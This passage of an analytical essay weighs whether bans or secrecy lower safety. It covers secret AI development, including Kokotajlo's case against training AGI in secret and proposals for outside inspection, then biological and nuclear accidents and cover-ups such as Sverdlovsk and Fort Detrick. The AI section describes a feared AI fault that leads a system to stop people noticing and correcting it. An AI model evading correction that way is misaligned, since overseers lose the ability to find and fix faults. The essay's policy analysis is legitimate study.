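Supporters should stop arguing that secrecy slows work if hidden projects turn out to keep pace with open ones that have similar money and talent. Historians could test this by measuring how long separate weapons programmes took to reach results that others had already reached in secret. If isolated teams usually took no more than a year or two, a ban on sharing would cause very little delay.

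The view would also be weaker if evidence from archives or defectors showed that a ban had led governments to start programmes they had not planned before. The convention is the obvious case to check, because a state could have seen its rivals' disarmament as an opportunity. Such programmes would settle the matter only if they outweighed those the ban had closed.

Testing successive generations of AI could undermine the premise about unsurvivable failures, but developers would have to predict, before each new model, which safety methods would still work on it, and be right many times as the models grew more capable. Testing on systems whose failures are survivable would then protect people against later failures they could not survive, so moving the work to places that skip such tests would be a much greater loss. A decade without a disaster would be far weaker evidence, because both sides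 expect humanity to survive the failures of early, weaker systems.

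## The view that secrecy does the harm and that restricted work can stay open to inspection

People who hold a third position think testing suffers because outsiders can't see the work, and that a government can limit work without hiding it. Most critics and supporters of bans assume instead that any work surviving a ban will be hidden. A government could cap what laboratories do and still send in inspectors, require publication, and even teach safety to people who break the rules. In the twenty-project example, this would mean fewer projects without making the careless two worse.

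### Secrecy without a ban

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this kind of argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear public alarm, faster competitors and a government shutdown, and to use it meanwhile to speed up their own research. The work would be legal, and the companies would hide it by choice rather than because of a ban.

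Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would bring in few independent experts, since each one might leak information. Kokotajlo mainly fears a fault that leads an AI system to stop people from noticing and correcting the fault. If the system is more capable than its makers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He thinks secret development would most likely produce a system with the wrong aims, and that the small group of decision-makers would believe it was safe.

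He proposes letting far more people inspect the work. Companies would publish their best internal test results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, and let their own employees criticise it in public. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret so that terrorists could not run a copy.

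An invented example shows why the number of people looking for faults might matter. If thirty insiders each have an independent 2% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one of them does is about 45%. Ten thousand outsiders, each with an independent chance of only 0.1%, would almost certainly find it. But the outsiders' chances are not independent if they all run the same tests, and if the fault never shows up through the access they have, none of them will find it, however many there are.

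Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make things worse by setting off a race. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. He concedes that under his proposals some dangerous people would learn of new capabilities sooner, and that the same small group would still make the decisions, though the public would be better informed.

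The companies' later dealings with outside evaluators support his point about access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all took part in a 2026 METR report on the risk of losing control of AI. A METR evaluator who worked on the report describes the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The evaluators had to show that each question was clearly linked to that risk, so they could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the material, and when they could finally talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

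### Publishing the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle was buying time and its second was "total research transparency". The plan would therefore restrict research while making it more open.

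Companies would keep their data centres, but the public could see nearly all their code, algorithms, experiments and training runs. Anyone could buy computing time there and run the same experiments as the companies' own staff. The model weights would stay inside, partly because everything leaving the site would share a limit of about one megabyte a second. A terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to get out, even using the whole limit. A public record would also keep a copy of everything that left, so somebody might notice the weights leaving.

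The METR evaluator thinks this would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Regulators would not have to foresee every trick, because many informed outsiders, including competitors, could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their rivals could read each one immediately.

The plan's designers admit, though, that openness could discourage some testing. A company that can't keep an embarrassing result private may decide not to run the test. Under a ban the problem is worse, because anyone who reports an accident is confessing to banned work.

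The more serious objection is that published ideas also reach people who break the rules. In the discussion under the plan's announcement, one reader argued that open research would probably lead to a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, so limits on giant data centres would do little good. This reader wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime. The reader also wanted inspectors, but only from governments, with Chinese officials and scientists constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

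The example of the thirty discoveries shows how much publication could help a hidden group. If a treaty slows the legal field to three discoveries a year, the field needs ten years to make all thirty. A hidden group making one a year would need thirty years alone, but it will have them all within ten if it can read everything the legal field publishes. Reading those papers saves the group less time as the legal field slows down, and much less if that field also makes only one discovery a year. Plan A relies mainly on this effect. It limits how many new algorithms anyone develops and lets AI improve mostly through more computing power, which inspectors can count.

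Its designers also compared it with more closed arrangements. In one, researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site and publish only reports that both governments have approved. In the strictest, nobody leaves the site, and only finished models are sent out. The designers guess, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under full transparency, 47% under the guarded site and 14% under the strictest version. They say they are not security experts, but the 47% figure is plausible because researchers who go home take their ideas with them. If these guesses are about right, the guarded site would leak most of what full transparency would, and only confining the scientists would prevent most of the leakage.

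Several replies to the critic were about what secrecy would achieve. One participant thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small groups could make little use of published ideas. Another pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad and said the main benefit of restricting knowledge was delay. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases, but was open to stricter measures if there were political will for them.

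Which side is right depends on where the worst mistakes are likely to happen. The plan's designers worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, so they accept leaks to get better-informed rules. The critic expects extinction if the laboratories keep making progress much as they do now, however closely the public watches, in which case better-informed rules would do little good.

### Inspectors inside closed projects

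The METR evaluator doubts that governments will agree to full transparency, because companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system that relies on outside auditors seems more likely.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a harder case, in which the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. Staff would have to report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever computing power had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The factor chosen would affect how often they reported. By her account, OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling of computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. A 64-fold increase would therefore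 require six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

She would also give staff a formal way to dissent anonymously through a representative, and a fast channel for emergencies. Her model for that channel is an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A board of technical experts could refuse permission to train a new model. These measures would address several of the problems that critics of bans associate with secret work. But most of the people involved would ultimately answer to the government that wanted the system built, so it matters that she would have Congress give the board legal authority that project leaders could not simply ignore.

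Inspection may also reduce the number of builders. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, model a powerful state facing a smaller one that may or may not want nuclear weapons. If the powerful state can't see whether the other is arming, it can do nothing, pay the smaller state to disarm verifiably, or attack. In an invented example, it sees a 50% chance that the smaller state badly wants weapons, and expects to lose 40 if such a state gets them. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then 20. If it would lose 30 by paying and 15 by going to war, it will attack. The smaller state can foresee this, and will arm even if it never wanted weapons for their own sake, because it would rather be attacked with them than without them.

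Benson and Wen find that when inspectors let the powerful state see who has armed, in most circumstances war becomes less likely and fewer states build weapons. They also find that the powerful state is more willing to pay for disarmament, because it is less likely to waste its money. Secrecy does better only in limited conditions, where doubt alone deters an attack without any state having to build weapons.

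Most governments have accepted this bargain. By 2012 only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. But those inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, not whether reactors are safe, so the permitted work can be poorly tested even when inspection is excellent.

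### Helping states that build anyway

Some builders will refuse inspectors, and other governments then have to decide whether to help them avoid accidents. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that the non-proliferation system makes unsafe arsenals more likely among the states that defy it, because it denies them critical materials. They use mathematical models to work out how the United States should respond to such a state.

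The players are the United States and the new nuclear state. The United States can condemn the programme and keep up the pressure, hoping the state abandons it. It can strike to keep the state from getting weapons. Or it can give up on stopping the state and help it make the weapons safer. The right choice depends on three things. The first is whether the American government is "purist", putting non-proliferation first, or "pragmatist", willing to trade some of that goal for safety. The second is whether the new nuclear state is large or small, friendly or hostile, cautious or reckless. The third is how far the programme has got, from before the first weapon to full deployment.

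An example with made-up numbers shows how these factors can change the answer. Suppose an unsafe foreign arsenal does 10 units of harm to the United States and a safer one does 6. A strike does 8 units of harm before the weapons are deployed and 20 afterwards, when the foreign state can hit back. Under pressure, that state gives up half the time if it has no weapon yet and one time in ten once it has one. A purist government counts helping a state that broke the rules as 6 more units of harm.

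| Stage of the programme | Condemn | Strike | Assist, for a pragmatist | Assist, for a purist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon yet | 5 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Weapon built, not deployed | 9 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Fully deployed | 9 | 20 | 6 | 12 |

The government picks the response with the smallest loss in the row. Pragmatist and purist governments both condemn a state that has no weapon yet. Once the state has built one, the pragmatist helps it and the purist strikes it. After deployment, the pragmatist still helps, but the purist goes back to condemning because a strike has become too dangerous.

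Feaver and Niou model a confrontation with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side tries to judge from the other's behaviour what kind of opponent it faces. Whatever kind of opponent each faces, North Korea most wants the United States never to attack, and the United States most wants North Korea never to deploy. In a hypothetical example, a state that knows it faces a pragmatic government can build a weapon and expect help instead of an attack. So a willingness to help can weaken the threat meant to stop the programme.

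Benson and Wen point out that Feaver and Niou do not model ambiguity about whether a state has armed. The omission matters for technologies that are easier to hide than nuclear weapons, because nobody can send safety advice to a laboratory they don't know about.

### What the United States has shared

In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, a paper written at Harvard, four American military officers (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996) argued for helping new nuclear states. They wanted to keep the NPT and to offer help only once a state had weapons. This help could include technical advice on securing warheads, training for guards, and procedures to prevent unauthorised use. They listed Britain, France and the Soviet Union as countries the United States had already helped to keep their weapons safe and secure. The practice began because President Kennedy feared "war by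 accident". After the Soviet Union broke up, a 1991 law let the United States help its successor states secure their nuclear material.

The Soviet case is the most surprising because the Americans were helping the country their own weapons were aimed at. But both sides stood to lose from an accidental launch, and some safety ideas can be shared without revealing much. Frketic and colleagues list an open press release as one possible way to share them.

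Sharing nuclear safety technology with Pakistan has been more difficult. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) includes Pakistan in its study of when the United States did and did not share this technology with rivals. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1967, so Pakistan, which tested in 1998 and never signed the treaty, is legally a non-nuclear state. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping such countries make nuclear weapons. Training guards or supplying fences is fairly easy to defend under that rule, but helping to build a lock into the warhead is much harder to defend, even though it might prevent more accidents. Pakistan also has reason to be wary, because engineers who help protect a weapon may learn where it is and how to disable it.

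### When help attracts new builders

Frketic and colleagues expected critics to say that safety help encourages proliferation. They answered that help given after proliferation can't have caused it. That is true of the state that receives the help, but other governments can see that it was helped and may be encouraged to proliferate too.

Safety help would stop reducing the expected number of accidents if it encouraged enough new builders to start. Suppose two builders each have a 10% chance of an accident in any year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.20 a year. If safety help cuts each builder's chance to 4%, the expected number falls to 0.08. Each newcomer who receives the same help adds 0.04, so if the offer persuades three more builders to start, the total returns to 0.20. If the help cut each builder's chance to 2% instead, it would take eight newcomers to cancel the benefit.

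A weapon made safer against accidents is just as destructive when its owner uses it deliberately. If each builder also had a 2% yearly chance of using its weapons deliberately, the total risk would be 0.24 without help and 0.12 with it. Each newcomer would add 0.06, so two would cancel the gain.

Evidence on whether help encourages countries to build a dangerous technology comes mostly from civilian nuclear power. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, found that peaceful nuclear assistance makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread, even when it consists only of training scientists or supplying reactors. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, replies that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join agreements such as the NPT, which gave them more to lose if they later decided to build weapons. Both could be right, because the same reactor could give a country useful skills and also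 be its reward for accepting inspectors. The net effect would depend on which mattered more to that country.

Neither finding settles the question about safety help. A government can't learn to build its first bomb from advice on guarding one, so the danger that Fuhrmann describes should be smaller. Such help could still make building weapons look like less of a burden, but the record is too short to measure that. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to build them regardless of what help the Americans later offered. Only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so it seems unlikely that safety help alone would attract three more. But in a field that is cheap to enter, three newcomers could appear within a year.

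Help with AI safety may carry more of the danger that Fuhrmann found. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, whereas advice on guarding a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Sharing such a method with a reckless developer could make its next model safer but also give the developer more money and more reason to build another.

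## Accidents in secret, banned and open biological programmes

Work on dangerous microbes has taken place under three sets of rules, so biology offers a rough test of whether bans or secrecy do more to lower safety. The Soviet weapons programme was always secret, and the Biological Weapons Convention made it illegal as well. The American programme, based at Fort Detrick in Maryland from 1943 to 1969, was secret but legal. University, public-health and vaccine laboratories have worked legally and mostly in the open. If bans lower safety, the Soviet record after the convention should be worse than the record of legal secret programmes. If secrecy lowers safety, legal and illegal secret programmes should have about equally bad records, and open laboratories should have better ones.

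Before the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty was the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their development or storage, so the early Soviet programme was lawful (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002, *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*). The convention allows peaceful work, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but without inspectors outsiders can't tell how much it holds or why. The Soviet programme expanded after the country signed in 1972 and employed some 60,000 people by the late 1980s.

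### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. The site was well outside the city when the army opened a laboratory there in 1949, but by the mid-1960s the city had grown around it. The Defence Ministry upgraded the plant anyway, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. That decision came before the ban, and secrecy made it easier because nearby residents did not know they had any reason to object.

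By the same account, a day crew removed two air filters to check them, and the night crew was not told and started the equipment without them. A worker noticed the fault, but shutting everything down took three hours. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that staff had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. A legal factory could also fail to pass on a message between shifts, but its workers might have had an outside inspector to complain to.

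The commander informed Moscow, where officials told him to keep quiet, and the military did not tell the city's health authorities what had escaped. The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths, with dates for most of them. By the end of 11 April, at least 21 of these people had died and at least 27 others had not yet fallen ill.

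Those 27 are the best evidence that the failure to warn people led to deaths. Spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent it. A warning on 2 April would have given doctors more than a week to protect people who lived or worked downwind. Instead, health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens. From mid-April the city also offered vaccination in the worst-hit district, and about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible had at least one dose. Some victims would probably have died even with a warning, so nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

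Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and inspectors at highway checkpoints burned meat coming from the south. The story was believable because anthrax had long been present in the region and livestock south of the city had died of it. In 1988, in the United States, Soviet doctors reported 79 intestinal cases, 17 skin cases and 64 deaths. *The 1979 Anthrax Leak* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) quotes the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who called the Soviet explanations "a consciously contrived fraud".

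The fraud deceived careful people, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time opponent of biological weapons. He reviewed the evidence for the CIA and doubted its theory of an airborne release. In 1988 he called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents.

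After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, contradicted the official story. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told George Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak, and he said so publicly that May. By his account, he had raised the matter at the time with the head of the KGB, who got the defence minister to order the plant scrapped, but "the laboratories were simply moved to another oblast", or region, so the work continued. Yeltsin also said that, after he became president, some of his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him. Leaders can hardly oversee a covert programme if their only information comes from the people running it. In 1998 a general at the Russian defence ministry was denying the accident again.

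### How Meselson's team found the source

Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to work out who had died. They started from a list of 68 names that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists. Then they asked relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, where each victim had been in early April.

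Five of the victims lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base beside Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they probably breathed in the spores during the day that week. The researchers knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, living and dead, and then mapped where each would have been in the daytime. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

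The local airport recorded the wind direction every three hours. Between the first reserve class and the first illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, and during the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of readings. Contaminated meat would not have killed people and sheep in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

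The team concluded that the spores escaped during the day, which fits badly with the account of a night crew's mistake. They also estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough that Compound 19 could have been doing the defensive research that the convention allows. American weapons experts thought the release must have been far larger. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, said that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

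The team found that victims had fallen ill up to 43 days after exposure, whereas earlier estimates for people, based on very few cases, were two to six days. Animal experiments had suggested such delays, but human evidence helps doctors decide how long exposed people should take antibiotics, and the cover-up kept this evidence from them for fifteen years.

### Fort Detrick

The American programme was not banned, but it began in haste because of the war, and staff did much of the work on open benches. The programme's post surgeon estimated that between 13% and 48% of laboratory workers became infected, depending on the microbe (Young, 2023, *Pandora's Gamble*).

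The War Department gave the public a more favourable account when it revealed the programme in January 1946. It announced that "extraordinary precautions" had kept proven infections to sixty, and that every patient had recovered or was recovering well. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji reprint the statement in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*. The laboratory's safety records, which Young consulted, show seventy infections in 1944 and 1945 alone. Of seventeen workers who caught brucellosis during the war, at least nine were permanently disabled or discharged on medical grounds. The two infection counts may use different definitions, but no outsider could have checked either.

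Safety inside the fence, however, improved a great deal. Arnold Wedum, a doctor and bacteriologist, arrived in 1946 and soon ran the safety division, which investigated how each infection had happened. Under the system described in the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011), staff could report an exposure without being punished, treatment was free, and annual blood tests caught infections that nobody had noticed. The safety staff assumed that every infection came from the laboratory until they had proof that it did not. Protective clothing helped to cut skin anthrax from 23 cases in 1944 and 1945 to two between 1948 and 1952. Tularaemia, or rabbit fever, was harder to control. It infected about fifteen workers a year until a better vaccine reduced that to one, according to *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents*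 (Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2004).

USAMRIID, the army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, counts 452 infections over the whole programme, or about sixteen a year. The book *Germs* gives 456, three of them fatal (two from anthrax and one from Bolivian haemorrhagic fever).

Wedum found many scientists unwilling to let safety get in the way of their research. In 1964 he told a meeting of safety experts that medical researchers resisted scrutiny more than engineers or chemists did. His talk shows that secrecy about weapons did not have to extend to safety. Vogel's dissertation on the Detrick scientists traces how the laboratory's safety equipment began as a way to contain secrets and became one of its main legacies to open science. Secret programmes therefore don't always lack safety knowledge, and this one developed many of the methods that open laboratories now use.

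The public had much less protection than the programme's workers. For about two decades the army released microbes and other materials that it believed harmless over American cities and workplaces without telling the people exposed. After it sprayed bacteria around San Francisco Bay in 1950, infections with one of the species rose in the sprayed communities over the next few years. The military called this a coincidence, but many civilian doctors disagreed. In 1951 army researchers deliberately exposed a disproportionate number of Black Americans to a fungus to see whether they were more susceptible to it. Congress did not hear the full extent of the testing until 1977. By the 1960s some tests needed approval at every level up to the president, but everyone who gave it belonged to the government that wanted the tests. Wedum's staff could count sick workers and ask them what had happened,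 whereas people who didn't know about a test had no reason to report anything.

After 1969 the United States kept only defensive research, and the medical part at Fort Detrick is unclassified. From 1989 to 2002 USAMRIID recorded five infections, about one every three years. Openness can't fully explain this low rate, because by then the institute also had better vaccines and equipment and no longer worked with weapons-scale quantities.

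### The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

The Soviet Union may also have had a serious accident while its programme was still legal. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan, and three died. The country had been free of home-grown smallpox since 1936. Health workers stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, but the government did not report it to the World Health Organization, although international rules required it to. The official report stayed secret until Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation in 2002.

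The first patient was a scientist on a fisheries research ship. The official report suggested that she caught the virus ashore in one of the ports, or that it had come from Afghanistan, where smallpox still circulated. Alan Zelicoff, a doctor at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, argued that it came from an outdoor weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Smallpox symptoms appear about thirteen days after infection, and her ship was sailing south of the island thirteen days before she fell ill. No port had reported a case, but this is weak evidence against infection ashore because Soviet officials often hid outbreaks, including this one. Documents give no details of a smallpox test on the island in 1971, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*.

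The strongest support comes from Petr Burgasov, a retired general, who said that a smallpox test had caused civilian deaths and that a research boat had come within 15 kilometres of the island. The broadcaster RFE/RL noted that he did not give the year. Burgasov's testimony is hard to judge because he had helped to write the false account of Sverdlovsk, but on Aralsk he was admitting something that his side had reason to deny. Tucker and Zilinskas think that the weapons programme was the likely cause. If so, the programme relied on distance to protect people who did not know about the danger.

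### Accidents in open laboratories

Open laboratories have had deadly accidents too, even with outside oversight. In 1978 smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. An official inquiry found that a government advisory group had inspected the laboratory and let the research continue, although its facilities fell well short of the required standard.

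In 2003 and 2004 researchers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) records one infection each in Singapore and Taipei. In Beijing two researchers fell ill, and sources differ on whether the virus spread to six or eleven other people. One researcher's mother died, and officials quarantined more than 200 people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research and vaccine site in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

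Legal civilian work has also caused far larger disasters. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. The government had licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure, and relied on manufacturers to check each batch. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Many investigators think the virus escaped from a laboratory, because it matched a strain that local laboratories used in diagnostic tests. If they are right, the accident killed more than four times as many people as Sverdlovsk. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to infections in the community and 29 to deaths.

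People in open laboratories hide accidents as well. A second company, Wyeth, made a vaccine that caused 37 cases of polio, and the report on them stayed confidential. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear for their reputations. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents on their list.

The United States requires laboratories working with the most dangerous microbes to report possible releases. Between 2003 and 2009 they sent 395 reports, seven of which involved infections. The annual number rose from none in 2003 to 192 in 2009, partly because research had expanded and partly, the National Research Council thinks, because regulators defined a release broadly. A country that collects such reports can look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

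### Ban or secrecy?

| Accident | Legal? | Secret? | Known harm to people | When outsiders learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick infections, 1943–1969 | Yes | Yes | About 450 infections, 3 deaths | Partial count in 1946 |
| Aralsk, 1971 | Yes, if a weapons test | Yes | 10 infections, 3 deaths | Still disputed |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Yes | At least 66 deaths | 1992 to 1994 |
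| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Yes | No | 164 severe paralyses, 10 deaths | Within weeks |
| Birmingham, 1978 | Yes | No | 1 death | Within weeks |
| Beijing SARS, 2004 | Yes | No | 2 researchers and 6 to 11 others infected, 1 death | Within weeks |

Secret and open work differ more clearly in the last column than in the death tolls. Outsiders soon identified the source of the three open accidents, and in the Cutter case the authorities withdrew the vaccine the same month it went on sale. An honest explanation of Sverdlovsk took more than a decade. However, the table includes only well-documented open accidents. Scientists argued for about thirty years over whether a laboratory had released the influenza strain that reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977. The source was probably vaccine research, which no treaty forbade.

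Comparing Aralsk and Sverdlovsk comes closest to isolating the effect of the ban, because the same government ran the same secret programme before and after the convention. It hid both outbreaks from the outside world. The convention gave it a further reason to lie about Sverdlovsk, since telling the truth would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. Soviet officials repeated the meat story at a 1986 conference of the convention's members. But the Aralsk outbreak, which happened before the ban, stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet government also hid epidemics that had nothing to do with weapons, to protect its image. The ban may have made the lie more elaborate, but the government was already concealing outbreaks before it.

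The American record makes it harder to blame secrecy alone. Detrick was secret, but after a terrible start it became much safer for its staff, because the safety division had the authority to investigate and nobody punished workers for reporting accidents. Secrecy mainly harmed people outside the programmes, who could neither avoid the risk nor get the right treatment, as happened with the US Army's outdoor tests, at Sverdlovsk and perhaps at Aralsk.

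The death tolls can't be compared directly because the programmes differed so much in size. Detrick employed about 3,900 people in 1943. If it had kept that many staff for 27 years, its three deaths would amount to one for every 35,000 years of work. At the same rate, a programme with 60,000 staff would lose about 34 people in twenty years. The known Soviet toll for the two decades after 1972 is 67, counting the Sverdlovsk victims and a scientist who died of Marburg virus in 1988 after a needle accident. That is 22 times Detrick's toll, but only about twice its death rate, or four times if the Soviet workforce averaged half its peak of 60,000.

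Even this adjusted figure is uncertain. It is based on staff numbers rather than hours spent on dangerous experiments, which nobody has counted for any of the three settings. It also compares deaths among Detrick's workers with deaths mostly among Sverdlovsk's residents. Nearly all the Soviet deaths come from one accident, on a day when the wind blew away from the city centre. With a different wind, the same mistake might have killed thousands of people or almost nobody.

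The comparison also leaves out every accident that stayed hidden. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that some will never come to light, and their list is likely to miss more outside the United States. The known Soviet cases surfaced through émigrés, defectors and the collapse of the state, so a covert programme in a country that never collapsed might appear to have had no accidents. Missing accidents would make the banned programme look safer than it was, so the true gap between Soviet and open work is probably wider than the known one. The missing accidents can't show whether the ban or the secrecy widened that gap.

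A programme that was restricted but open to foreign inspectors would help to separate the two, but biological weapons provide no example.

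## Nuclear secrecy, test bans and the safety of weapons and reactors

Nuclear programmes make it easier to judge the effects of secrecy separately from those of a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union made plutonium and warheads legally but in secret, so a ban can't explain the accidents and cover-ups in their programmes. Governments later limited nuclear test explosions, and people still disagree about whether those limits made the remaining weapons less safe.

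### Radiation experiments on people

In 1994 President Clinton asked fourteen private citizens to investigate radiation experiments that the American government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974, and gave them access to secret files. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995), counted nearly 4,000 experiments. Most used a small dose of a radioactive tracer, a substance that doctors can follow through the body, and probably did no physical harm.

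Doses were usually low partly because reviewers checked them. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, also supplied radioactive material to hospitals and universities. Each had to set up a local committee to review the risks, and an AEC panel then reviewed the applications again. The full *ACHRE Report* found that researchers widely followed this system. It found no similar review for external radiation, such as X-rays, and some patients died soon after large doses. Tracer studies with radioactive iodine exposed about 500 people, including children, to more than minimal risk, but were expected to cause only 1.3 extra thyroid cancers in the whole group.

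The AEC advertised its tracer programme widely but treated the wartime experiments differently. Doctors had injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients during and after the Second World War, according to the Department of Energy's *Righting Past Wrongs*. In December 1946 the bomb project's deputy medical director recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, but officials soon reversed the decision. The committee found that the AEC feared bad publicity and lawsuits, even where nobody had mentioned national security. In April 1949 the AEC's insurance and public relations staff were still reviewing medical papers before release. The insurance branch considered whether one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The committee's notes also record a 1947 proposal to classify every document with information about known medical or public health hazards.

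Some of the rules meant to protect patients were also hard to find. In 1947 the AEC's general manager wrote that researchers should obtain patients' informed consent, but the agency hardly circulated the letters, and researchers at its laboratories later wrote to ask what the policy was. In February 1953 the defence secretary issued consent rules for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare in a Top Secret memorandum. The army produced an unclassified version four months later, and its surgeon general then sent contractors the rules as a "nonmandatory guide".

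Far more people died from uranium mining, which was no secret to the officials in charge. Government scientists studied miners who were breathing radon at levels already known to be hazardous, but the government neither required proper ventilation nor adequately warned the men. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) nevertheless quotes the committee's judgment that radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later dishonesty. That judgment can hardly apply to the miners, and the committee had only fragments of the records for most experiments.

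### The Green Run

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for American bombs. In 1949 the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plants from the gases they gave off, but Hanford's pollution controls worked so well that the Air Force's instruments could not detect the plant's gases from more than two miles away. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the contractor, General Electric, therefore agreed to a deliberate release.

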